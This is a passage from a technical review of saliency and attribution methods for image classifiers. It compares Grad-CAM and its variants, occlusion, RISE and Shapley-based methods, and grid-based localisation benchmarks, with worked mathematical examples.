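| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

A channel that responds to fur gets a positive weight because of the visible animal, and the same weight then highlights the fur of the hidden one. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM produce the same error without using gradients. (Score-CAM weights a channel by the class score that the network gives when the channel's own map masks the image.) The error therefore comes from using one weight per channel for the whole grid, and averaging gradients is only one way to get such a weight.

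Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the image. With random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at a position is at least a positive constant times the norm of the image patch there, whether or not the linear layer uses that position. Part of this effect comes from the final ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero. Random channel weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the ReLU leaves a positive average, which makes this result weaker evidence than the one for the trained network.

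HiResCAM's map can mislead despite its perfect score. The gradient is zero in nine of the feature map's 14 rows, so the stretched map is blank over 61% of the image. The part of the image that cannot affect the network's output is smaller, at 24%, because the receptive fields of the top five rows extend down into the blank area. The map is correct for positions in the feature map, but a reader who treats it as a map of pixels would conclude that the network did not use parts of the image that it could use.

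### Averaging as a projection

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as two ends of a range. They arrange the gradients in a matrix $G$ with one row per position and one column per channel. Each method replaces $G$ with some weight matrix $W$ of the same shape, multiplies it entry by entry with the feature map, and sums each row to get the score of a position. HiResCAM uses $W = G$. Grad-CAM replaces every entry with the mean of its column:

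$$W_{\text{GC}} = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}G = uu^{\top}G, \qquad u = \frac{\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $N$ ones. This projects each channel's gradient onto the uniform vector, which means that it keeps the component that is the same at all positions and discards the rest. In the example, $G$ is the column (3, −1), the projection is (1, 1) and the discarded part is (2, −2). The squared length falls from 10 to 2.

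The singular value decomposition writes the same matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term combines one pattern over positions, $u_i$, with one pattern over channels, $v_i$. Keeping the first $r$ terms gives a matrix $\hat G_r$ of rank $r$. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose SVD-Fusion CAM, which uses $\hat G_r$ as its weights, with $r$ between 1 and 3. Keeping all the terms would give HiResCAM. With one term, every channel shares a single spatial pattern, which the gradients determine. Grad-CAM's matrix also has rank one (or zero, if every average is zero), but its spatial pattern is always uniform, whatever the gradients are.

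Their error bound concerns small changes to the feature map. If the feature map changes by $\Delta A$, the score changes to first order by $\langle G, \Delta A\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The weights $W$ predict a change of $\langle W, \Delta A\rangle$ instead, and

$$\big|\langle G, \Delta A\rangle - \langle W, \Delta A\rangle\big| \le \lVert G - W\rVert_F\, \lVert \Delta A\rVert_F$$

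where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Among all weight matrices of rank $r$ or less, $\hat G_r$ makes this bound smallest, and Grad-CAM's bound is never smaller than that of $\hat G_1$.

The proof is short. The left side is the size of $\langle G - W, \Delta A\rangle$, so the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank $r$ or less is closer to $G$ than $\hat G_r$. For Grad-CAM, $uu^{\top}G$ is an orthogonal projection, so Pythagoras gives

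$$\lVert G - uu^{\top}G\rVert_F^2 = \lVert G\rVert_F^2 - \lVert u^{\top}G\rVert^2 \ge \lVert G\rVert_F^2 - \sigma_1^2 = \lVert G - \hat G_1\rVert_F^2$$

because $\lVert u^{\top}G\rVert$ cannot exceed $\sigma_1$ for any vector $u$ of length one. Equality holds exactly when the uniform vector is a leading spatial pattern of $G$.

Under global average pooling, the uniform vector is the only pattern, and all the methods coincide. The paper's abstract gives a stricter condition for equality, that the gradient must be spatially flat, but the proof does not support this. For example, if one channel has gradients (3, 3) and another has (1, −1), the uniform vector is the leading pattern and Grad-CAM does as well as $\hat G_1$. The second channel is not flat, but both methods discard it.

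A smaller bound does not by itself make an explanation better. HiResCAM has zero error by this measure, but in the images that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues analysed, their truncated maps concentrated more of their score on annotated objects and tumours than HiResCAM's did, even though the first term held only 30 to 35% of the squared gradient. They conclude that choosing the rank involves a trade-off between fidelity to the gradient and spatial concentration. The bound does not show whether the more concentrated map also represents the network more faithfully.

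The bound is also a worst case. If a channel changes by the same amount at every position, Grad-CAM predicts the first-order change exactly. In the example, raising both values by 1 raises the score by 3 − 1 = 2, and Grad-CAM's two weights of 1 also give 2. The bound covers only small changes. Where the network is saturated, $G$ is zero, so every method in the range has zero error and a blank map, even though removing the features altogether might still change the score a great deal.

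### Other averages, and LayerCAM

Several relatives of Grad-CAM keep one weight per channel and change how they compute it. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, were concerned that a plain average favours features that cover a large area, so that parts of an object, or smaller copies of it, fade from the map. Their method takes a weighted sum of the positive gradients only:

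$$\alpha_k = \sum_p a_{k,p}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{k,p}}\right)$$

The coefficients $a_{k,p}$ come from a derivation with second and third derivatives. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in that derivation. Among other things, it treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature map. They also simplified the formula that most implementations use to

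$$a_{k,p} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{k,p}}\sum_q A_{k,q}}$$

On VGG-16 the second term in the denominator is usually small, so the coefficients stay close to ½. For one sample image they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, apart from outliers. A constant factor doesn't affect the display, so the result is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. The outliers can be enormous because the denominator can get very close to zero. Across 10,000 images, Lerma and Lucas saw coefficients as extreme as −1.4 million.

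Another test dimmed the low-scoring parts of each image and compared the network's output for the right class. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM by a factor of 1.24 with gradients from before the softmax and 1.27 with gradients from after it. Simply averaging the positive gradients achieved most of that gain, with factors of 1.16 and 1.25.

Dropping negative gradients does not solve the problem of using one weight for all positions. If a channel has gradients of 1 and −5 at two positions, Grad-CAM gives it a weight of −2, while the positive-only average gives it +0.5, so it counts in favor of the class at both positions. This may be why Grad-CAM++ put more of its map in the dead zone than Grad-CAM did.

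XGrad-CAM weights each gradient by the share of the channel's activation at that position. In the example, the weight is ⅘ · 3 + ⅕ · (−1) = 2.2, and the map is (8.8, 2.2). (Taimeskhanov and colleagues' definition has an extra factor of $1/N$, which does not affect the display.) The map now adds up to 11, the correct total for the channel, but XGrad-CAM divides this total among positions in proportion to activation. This division assumes that activations are not negative. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the method did worse than chance on brain scans with a network whose activations can be negative, but they do not count this result against the method in the ReLU networks it was designed for.

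Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of using a single weight for the whole channel. Unlike HiResCAM, it first sets negative gradients to zero, so evidence against the class can no longer cancel evidence for it. In the example with the floppy-ear and snout channels, this removes the two negative products and changes the scores of the positions from 5 and 1 to 6 and 3.

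| Method | Treatment of the gradient | Map for the example |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | keeps every gradient in place | (12, −1) |
| LayerCAM | keeps positive gradients in place | (12, 0) |
| XGrad-CAM | average weighted by activation | (8.8, 2.2) |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | average of positive gradients | (6, 1.5) |
| Grad-CAM | plain average | (4, 1) |

The last three maps have the same proportions, 4 to 1. With a single channel, the weight can only rescale the map or flip its sign. Methods with one weight per channel can therefore produce maps of different shapes only by giving the channels different relative weights.

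LayerCAM is meant to make earlier layers usable. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps became worse at earlier layers, and that on ResNets it failed to locate the object at all in the stages with larger grids. They attribute this to the small receptive fields in these layers, which capture only local features. Sharing one weight across all positions probably contributes too, because an edge detector in an early layer fires all over the picture, and an edge can matter on a dog's ear but not on the carpet.

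### When the output concerns one place

A classifier's score usually applies to the whole image. If the image contains two birds, a network with global average pooling counts both beaks equally, so one weight for the beak channel is correct. An object detector instead scores each box separately, and a segmentation network scores each pixel. The score for the right-hand bird's box may depend on the beak channel only around that bird. Averaging spreads this gradient over the whole grid, so the heatmap highlights the left-hand bird as strongly as the right-hand one.

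Yamauchi measured the effect in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, using the detector Faster R-CNN on photographs from the COCO dataset. A map passes the test if its highest point lies inside the object's box. Grad-CAM passed for 38.9% of detections, Grad-CAM++ for 64.9%, and SSGrad-CAM, an earlier method by Yamauchi and Ishikawa, for 91.1%. SSGrad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's weight but also multiplies each position by the absolute value of its own gradient, divided by the largest absolute gradient in the channel. In the two-position example this gives (4, 0.33). The second value is smaller than under Grad-CAM but still has the wrong sign, because taking the absolute value removes the minus sign.

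ODAM, which multiplies activations by smoothed gradients without averaging over the whole grid, scored 91.6%, almost the same as SSGrad-CAM. Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM therefore seems to come from restoring some spatial pattern, however a method does it. Yamauchi's own SSGrad-CAM++, which combines that pattern with weights in the style of Grad-CAM++, reached 98.1%.

*Seg-XRes-CAM*, by Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, examines an extension of Grad-CAM to segmentation that sums the class scores over a chosen region and averages the gradient of that sum over all positions. Every position therefore receives the same channel weights, even though the top left corner, for example, probably had no influence on a region in the bottom right. Seg-XRes-CAM instead pools the gradient over small windows. A window of one position gives HiResCAM, and a window as large as the grid gives Grad-CAM.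 With sizes in between, only neighbouring positions share a weight. On a handful of sample images, the resulting maps followed the chosen region and resembled those of RISE, a method that masks random parts of the input. These comparisons were visual, without a score over a whole dataset.

### Transformers that classify from one token

Many vision transformers add a *class token* to the patch tokens. This token has no location in the image. It gathers information from the patches through attention, and the final classifier uses only this token. After the last attention step, the patch tokens no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM weights computed there by averaging the gradient over the patches are therefore zero for every channel, and the map is blank.

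HiResCAM's map of the patches would also be blank, so averaging is not the cause. The blank map is correct, because nothing in those patch tokens reaches the classifier. The solution is to compute the map at an earlier point in the network, the input to the last attention step, where the patches still influence the class token and have nonzero gradients.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe another common choice, which uses the class token's gradient as the channel weights for the patch tokens. This fills the blank map, but after the last attention step the map does not show contributions. It multiplies each patch's values by the class token's gradient, so a patch can score highly even though its vector there had no effect on the output. Averaging the gradient over all tokens, including the class token, has the same effect at that point, because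 only the class token has a nonzero gradient. *LeGrad* (2024) compared Grad-CAM with and without the class token in the gradient computation, found a marginal improvement with it, and considers both options valid.

Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one image and one standard transformer, depending on the layer, the place within the layer and the source of the weights. Of the 175 papers they read that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, 101 cited only the original method or others designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that had made one. For most such published maps, readers may therefore not know whether the weights came from the patches or the class token, and so what the map measures.

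### The case for averaging

Averaging can reduce noise in the gradient. Suppose each gradient in a channel equals a common value plus an independent fluctuation. Averaging over $N$ positions keeps the common value and divides the standard deviation of the fluctuation by $\sqrt{N}$, which is 7 for a grid of 49 positions and 14 for 196. If a channel matters about equally wherever it is active, one averaged weight is then more reliable than 49 separate ones.

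There is little direct evidence for this. Selvaraju and colleagues tried taking the largest gradient in each channel instead of the average, and the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 59.96%. They suggest that a maximum is less robust to noise. But the difference is only 0.31 percentage points. The maximum also gives one weight per channel, so the experiment does not compare averaging with keeping the positions separate.

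Two other observations fit the argument better. Hasany and colleagues concede that unpooled maps tend to be too fine to cover everything the network needs for its prediction. The truncated maps of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, which also discard much of the variation between positions, located objects better than HiResCAM did. But both observations concern how well a map covers or finds an object, and a smoother map may do that better without being more faithful.

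Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, so its fluctuations between positions are not measurement error. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature map, the gradients are the trained weights and are the same for every image. A difference between +3 and −1 is then a permanent part of how the network computes the score, and averaging it away is an error. With more layers above, the gradient at a position also depends on which ReLUs are active, and a slight change to the image can alter it. Averaging may then remove variation that a reader would not want to see. To tell which case applies, a reader could recompute the gradients for slightly altered copies of the image and check whether the differences between positions persist.

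## What removing a whole region measures

Occlusion directly measures the effect of removing part of an image, such as a dog's ear. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the image, which can be very different.

### Occlusion, one patch at a time

The user chooses a patch size, a step width (the *stride*) and a filler colour. A square of that size and colour moves across the image row by row from the top left corner, and the network classifies the image at each position. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* plots the probability of the correct class against the square's position. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" because a ball was still visible.

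*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64-by-64-pixel square and a stride of 8 for its occlusion maps. On a 224-pixel image, the square takes 21 positions in each direction, so the method needs 441 runs of the network, plus one on the untouched image. A stride of 4 would raise the 441 to 1,681.

When the stride is smaller than the patch, each pixel lies under several patches. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds each patch's relative drop in output to all the pixels under it, then divides the finished map by its total. If the patches stay inside the image, central pixels score higher because more patches cover them. With the settings above, a corner pixel lies under one patch and a central pixel under 64, so equal drops everywhere would make the central pixel's score 64 times as high. Dividing each pixel's sum by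 its number of patches corrects this. A smaller stride makes the map smoother, but every score still comes from the effects of removing 64-pixel squares.

The patch size can change the result completely. Ancona and colleagues occluded one photograph with patches of several sizes, and only the larger ones produced a map that focused on the main subject. This is probably because a small patch leaves enough of the subject visible for the network to classify it.

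### Random masks and image segments

RISE hides many places at once. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeps each cell with probability one half, enlarges the grid smoothly and shifts it by a random amount. It then multiplies the image by this mask, so the hidden areas fade to zero without sharp edges. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it:

$$R_p = \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(x \odot M)\;\big|\;M_p = 1\,\big]$$

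*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this reading ignores the intermediate mask values that the smoothing creates. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In a RISE map, a pixel far from anything the network uses gets roughly the average output over all masks, not zero, so only the differences within the map are informative.

Other methods first cut the image into segments, often called superpixels, that follow its colours and edges. LIME hides random sets of segments and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which segments are visible. Each segment's coefficient is its score. KernelSHAP fits a similar model, but weights the sets so that the coefficients equal the segments' Shapley values when the fit includes every possible set. Using every set takes $2^d$ runs of the network for $d$ segments, so in practice users sample the sets.

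| Method | Runs of the network for one map |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square, stride 8 | 441, plus the untouched image |
| Occlusion of each pixel separately | 50,176, plus the untouched image |
| LIME | typically 1,000 |
| RISE | 4,000 (VGG-16) or 8,000 (ResNet-50) |
| Exact Shapley values, 10 segments | 1,024 |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 segments | 1,048,576 |
| KernelSHAP | as many sampled sets as the user chooses |

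### Joint effects and sums of single effects

Suppose a and b in the earlier example, max(a, b) with a = 4 and b = 3, are the evidence from two dogs in one photograph. Removing the first dog lowers the output by 1 and removing the second lowers it by 0, because the other dog's evidence remains. Removing both lowers it by 4, so the single removals add up to only a quarter of the joint effect.

If the network needs both parts, the single effects instead add up to more than the joint effect. Suppose it recognises a bicycle by its two wheels, and the less visible wheel determines the score, so that the output is min(a, b). With the same values, the output is 3. Removing either wheel or both lowers the output by 3. The single effects add up to 6, twice the joint effect and twice the whole output.

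Splitting the output into interaction terms explains both cases. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the parts in the set $T$ are visible, and suppose it is zero when nothing is. Each part has a term equal to its output when it is visible alone. Each larger set has a term $m(T)$ for whatever the terms of its smaller subsets leave unexplained. For max(a, b) the terms are 4 for a, 3 for b and −3 for the pair. For min(a, b) they are 0, 0 and +3. For any region $R$ made up of several parts,

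$$\text{effect of removing } R \text{ at once} = \sum_{T \cap R \neq \emptyset} m(T)$$

$$\text{sum of single removals} = \sum_{T} |T \cap R|\; m(T)$$

$$\text{sum of Shapley values} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T \cap R|}{|T|}\; m(T)$$

Joint removal counts each term that involves any part of the region once. Adding up single removals counts a term once for each part of the region it involves, so it counts the pair's term twice in both examples. Shapley values divide each term equally among the parts it involves.

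All three agree for every region if the output is additive, meaning it is a constant plus a separate function of each part. All the terms for pairs and larger sets are then zero. Ancona and colleagues state the stricter condition that the model must be linear. Input times gradient needs linearity, but single removals, Shapley values and integrated gradients do not. For $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, these last three methods give each input a score of 1, and removing both inputs lowers the output by 2.

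Completeness makes the scores add up to the effect of removing everything, but it doesn't guarantee that a smaller region's scores add up to the effect of removing that region. In the picture of two dogs, integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete. Integrated gradients gives the first dog 4 and Shapley values give it 2.5, but removing it lowers the output by only 1. The mismatch comes from the pair's interaction term, which connects the region to the rest of the image. If no interaction crosses a region's border, its Shapley values do add up to the effect of removing it, however strongly the parts inside interact. The same is true of integrated gradients if the baseline and the filler are the same.

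Class probabilities make it unlikely that a region's effect can be isolated from the rest of the image, because the softmax divides by a sum over all classes. Evidence for a dog on one side of a picture therefore lowers the probability of a cat on the other. Raw class scores at least avoid this source of interaction.

### Testing the agreement with Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues turned this comparison into a test. A method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set of n inputs, their scores add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero. Removing one input at a time, which they call Occlusion-1, satisfies the property for n = 1 by definition. When n is the total number of inputs, the property is completeness.

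Since no method passes for every n on a network with interactions, they measured how close each one comes. For each example, they drew 100 random sets of n inputs and correlated the sets' summed scores with the changes in output from removing them. They repeated this for n from one to about 80% of the inputs, and averaged the correlations over a thousand examples per dataset.

Two of the image networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, each with four nonlinearities. The other two were a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and the much larger Inception V3 for ImageNet photographs. Two more networks classified film reviews.

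| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | exact for single inputs; the correlation fell as n grew in every experiment |
| Integrated gradients | better than Occlusion-1 at capturing the effect of many inputs together |
| DeepLIFT | close to integrated gradients in most tests |
| Epsilon-LRP | the same as input times gradient with ReLUs |
| Input times gradient | closest of the gradient methods to Occlusion-1 in some networks, such as the fully connected MNIST network with tanh units |

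On a shallow network for film reviews, which behaved almost linearly, all the methods gave the same scores and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a contribution.

Occlusion-1 and integrated gradients are similar in form. Ancona and colleagues show that a pixel's Occlusion-1 score equals its value times its average gradient as that pixel alone is reduced to zero. Integrated gradients also averages the gradient, but reduces all the pixels together, which is consistent with its advantage on larger sets of pixels.

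On one of their handwritten zeros, for example, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle, while Occlusion-1 did not. They then removed pixels in the order each map ranked them. For about the first 20 pixels, the output changed faster with the Occlusion-1 ranking, but after that it changed more with the integrated gradients ranking. They suggest that no single empty pixel matters much while its neighbours are still there, but that losing several together lowers the network's score. This is the same redundancy as in the picture of two dogs, but spread over many pixels.

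The test is limited as evidence about regions because its random sets are pixels scattered over the whole image. A method could predict their effects well but fail on a compact patch such as an ear. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so scores that were all twice as large as they should be would still pass. The test did not include Grad-CAM.

### Regions as players and regions as sums

A map with one score per segment can be made by removing segments or by adding up pixel scores. The two kinds of map look alike but can rank regions differently. In the table below, a and b are the summed pixel values of two regions, and removing a region sets its sum to zero.

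| Method | max(a, b) = 4 | min(a, b) = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of each region | 1 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Shapley values of the regions | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| RISE, each region kept or hidden whole | 4 and 3.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, added up in each region | 4 and 0 | 0 and 3 |

In the second column, every removal method assigns the two regions equal importance, which is correct if the network needs both. The summed gradients assign all the importance to the region with the weaker evidence.

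*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) also sums pixel attributions over regions. It computes integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline, so that neither dark nor bright pixels drop out. It segments the image six times, from fine to coarse, and widens each segment by five pixels to include its edges. Starting from an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area, and it ranks segments by the order in which they are added.

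Completeness fixes only the total score for the whole image, so it does not support Kapishnikov and colleagues' argument that, of two regions, the one with the larger sum should matter more to the classifier. Their argument from experience is better. They found single-pixel scores unreliable. For a function of two pixels that were equally important at its peak, integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero. Sums over larger regions were more reliable. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the scores for "cat" had a positive sum over the cat and a negative sum over the dog. Summing can therefore cancel errors between neighbouring pixels, but the sum still does not measure the effect of removing the region.

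SWAG is simpler and scores regions without removing them. In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues take the largest absolute gradient over the three colours at each pixel and average it within each of about 300 superpixels. (They use guided backpropagation, a variant that also discards negative signals on the backward pass through the ReLUs.) This needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas LIME and RISE need thousands of runs, and more as the number of regions grows. Because absolute gradients measure sensitivity without its sign, a SWAG score does not show whether a superpixel is evidence for or against a class. It also does not estimate the effect of removing the superpixel.

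### Pictures unlike the training data

The main objection to removing a region is that the resulting image is unlike any in the network's training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. This *missingness bias* also affects attribution maps. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight filler colours, the top-ranked regions for different colours agreed hardly better than those of random maps.

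Black squares that cover removed regions can together look like a crossword, though no single square does. A removal method cannot separate such interactions between fillers from interactions between parts of the photograph. The problem is probably worse for methods that hide more of the image. One 64-pixel square covers 8% of the image, while RISE hides half of it on average. Integrated gradients, a gradient method, is also affected because it runs the network on blends of the image and a baseline. Input times gradient avoids the problem because it uses only the original image.

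The shape of the removed region affects the result, as does the colour that fills it. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 lost accuracy faster when they greyed out random patches than when they greyed out the most relevant ones first. The relevant patches tend to lie together, so removing them scatters less grey across the image. A hole cut exactly around a pair of sunglasses can also let the network recognise them from their outline, which makes them seem less important than they are. Filling the outline of a prairie grouse with black makes the bird seem more important than it is, because the network often mistakes the black shape for a black grouse.

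Changing the filler helps only partly. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes occlusion with random pixel values, which are less likely than a plain square to introduce a new feature. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves information behind, and Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often fill in the details of a small blurred area. A generative model can paint in something realistic, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that it may redraw what the user wanted to remove, such as a dog's snout. The drop in output then measures what the snout adds beyond what the rest of the dog already implies, which is a reasonable quantity but differs from the effect of showing the network a dog without a snout.

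Balasubramanian and Feizi propose removing regions at the hidden layers instead. Their *layer masking* carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, it fills the edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring values so that the hole does not create a false edge. The final pooling layer then averages only the visible positions. With half of the 16 by 16 patches removed at random, ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of ImageNet images correctly. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of patches removed was 0.577, compared with 0.240 for filling the patches with grey and 0.181 for black.

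Layer masking requires access to the network's internals and changes how the network computes its output. It is also not always the best choice. A ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches performed better with grey filler than with layer masking when a scrambled mask left parts of a large object, such as a pizza, visible.

Vision transformers allow cleaner removal, because the user can drop the tokens of the hidden patches and run the network on the rest, without choosing a filler colour. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports masked images that a ResNet-50 misclassified but that transformers still classified correctly with the masked patches' tokens dropped. However, the method can only remove whole tokens, and it cannot be used to explain a ResNet.

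Retraining on masked images also reduces the bias. Jain and colleagues found that it made LIME's maps for a ResNet distinguishable from random ones, but those maps explain the retrained network, not the original. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, train a single substitute model on randomly masked inputs. If training succeeds fully, the substitute outputs each label's probability given the visible pixels. The change in its output when a region is removed then measures how informative that region is about the label, which may not match how much the original network relied on that region.

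The fix that needs the least computation leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fit a linear transformation of the class scores so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the intact one. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of inputs hidden, because the bias depends strongly on that fraction. On medical datasets, including brain scans and chest X-rays, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

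The correction is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask hides the evidence for it, so it may also shrink some real removal effects. Its only input is the class scores, so it cannot distinguish a drop caused by removing the tumour from one caused by the network's response to the black squares. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the full transformation would have about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are many classes.

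## Controlled grids and comparison at the same layer

Checking an attribution map requires knowing which parts of the image the network used, and nobody knows this for an ordinary photograph. Outlining the object isn't enough, because networks also use backgrounds. Grids of photographs partly solve this problem. If a network is sure that one photograph shows a goldfish and another shows a violin, and the two are combined into one image, most of the evidence for "goldfish" should come from the goldfish's cell.

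Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used such grids in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* to compare methods at the same layers of VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues later added LRP and five more networks: VGG-19, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet.

### Four photographs in one image

Each grid holds two by two ImageNet photographs and measures 448 by 448 pixels. Only photographs that the network classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99 qualify. For the class shown in cell $i$, the *localisation score* is the share of the map's positive values that falls in that cell:

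$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{cell } i} R_p^+}{\sum_{\text{all } p} R_p^+}, \qquad R_p^+ = \max(0, R_p)$$

A perfect map scores 1 and an even one 0.25. The three settings differ in which cells can influence the class score.

| Setting | How the network handles the grid | What can influence the score for a cell's class |
|---|---|---|
| GridPG | processes the whole grid and pools one score per class | every cell |
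| DiPart | processes the whole grid, with a separate classifier for each cell | the cell, and nearby parts of its neighbours |
| DiFull | processes each photograph alone, with a separate classifier for each | only the cell itself |

GridPG, the grid pointing game, comes from earlier work by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele. Its weakness is that a low score can result from the network's behavior rather than a flaw in the attribution method. In one grid with two breeds of dog, occlusion attributed the first dog's class to both dogs, and the second dog did influence the score for that class. DiFull removes this ambiguity because the other cells have no connection to the output.

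GridPG uses four different classes per grid, so 500 grids give 2,000 maps per method. In DiFull and DiPart, the top-left and bottom-right cells show different photographs of the same class, and 1,000 grids give 2,000 maps for those two cells. The repeated class helps identify methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

Rao and colleagues applied every method at three depths: the image, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. In VGG-19, the middle and last layers are the 9th and 16th convolutional layers.

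### The same method at two depths

At the input in GridPG, IxG and integrated gradients spread their positive values almost evenly over the four cells. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives did worse. Their median score on VGG-19 was below 0.25, and their maps highlighted edges in every cell. At the last layer, IxG and integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM.

In all seven networks, IxG and integrated gradients improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM stayed poor until close to the last layer.

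A score near 0.25 doesn't prove that a map is uninformative. Suppose each cell has positive values adding up to 100, while the negative values add up to −60 in the right cell and −100 in each of the others. The localisation score is 0.25, yet the whole net contribution lies in the right cell. (Blurring a map before scoring it lets such values cancel.)

Rao and colleagues also measured whether different methods do well on the same grids. The table gives the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's localisation scores at the last layer and those of two other methods at the input. The figures for the two smaller networks come from their 2022 study.

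| Network | IxG at the input | Integrated gradients at the input |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| VGG-19 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The ResNet rows show the effect of layer most clearly, because Grad-CAM and IxG give the same map at the last layer of a ResNet. The 0.10 for ResNet-152 therefore in effect compares IxG with itself at two depths. Changing the layer alone, without averaging, is enough to make the results almost unrelated.

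### How much of the agreement is algebra

Rao and colleagues conclude that apparent differences between some methods disappear when the methods are compared at the same layer. Five of their seven networks end in global average pooling, which makes IxG, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and Grad-CAM algebraically equivalent at the last layer. Small differences can arise only from details such as whether negative values are removed before or after stretching the map.

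Occlusion adds little independent evidence in these five networks. The class score is a sum over positions, so setting a 5 by 5 window of the last feature map to zero lowers the score by the sum of the window's 25 IxG scores. Occlusion's map is therefore a blurred IxG map. The sum also makes the gradient the same at every position, which is why the plain gradient gets the same localisation score on every grid in the experiment.

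In VGG-11 and VGG-19, max pooling and three fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer, so the methods need not agree there. IxG, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion still localised similarly well at that layer, and on VGG-19 all the tested methods correlated moderately to strongly with one another there.

The grid itself may have helped, because it probably makes gradients more alike across positions than they would be for a single photograph. The VGG classifier handles an image of double width and height by sliding over the feature map and averaging its outputs. Each photograph covers 7 by 7 positions, so the classifier is applied at 8 by 8 places, and a central position falls within up to 49 of them. The gradient at that position is then an average over many placements of the classifier.

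Some differences remain even at the last layer. On VGG-19, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and RISE still localised poorly on about half of the grids. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM both discard negative gradients, although only Grad-CAM++ averages over positions. In a network with global average pooling, these two would give nearly the same map, but it would differ from that of IxG and Grad-CAM, which keep the evidence against a class.

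Averaging does make a difference at earlier layers. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, applied LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ at the end of each network's first stage, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Both methods start from the positive gradients at the same layer, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of averaging.

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
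|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, no averaging | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM++, averaging | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

LayerCAM scored better on all four networks. The score combines a removal test with measures of how compact the map is and how little it changes when the method runs again on the masked image, so it doesn't measure faithfulness alone.

### The disconnected copy

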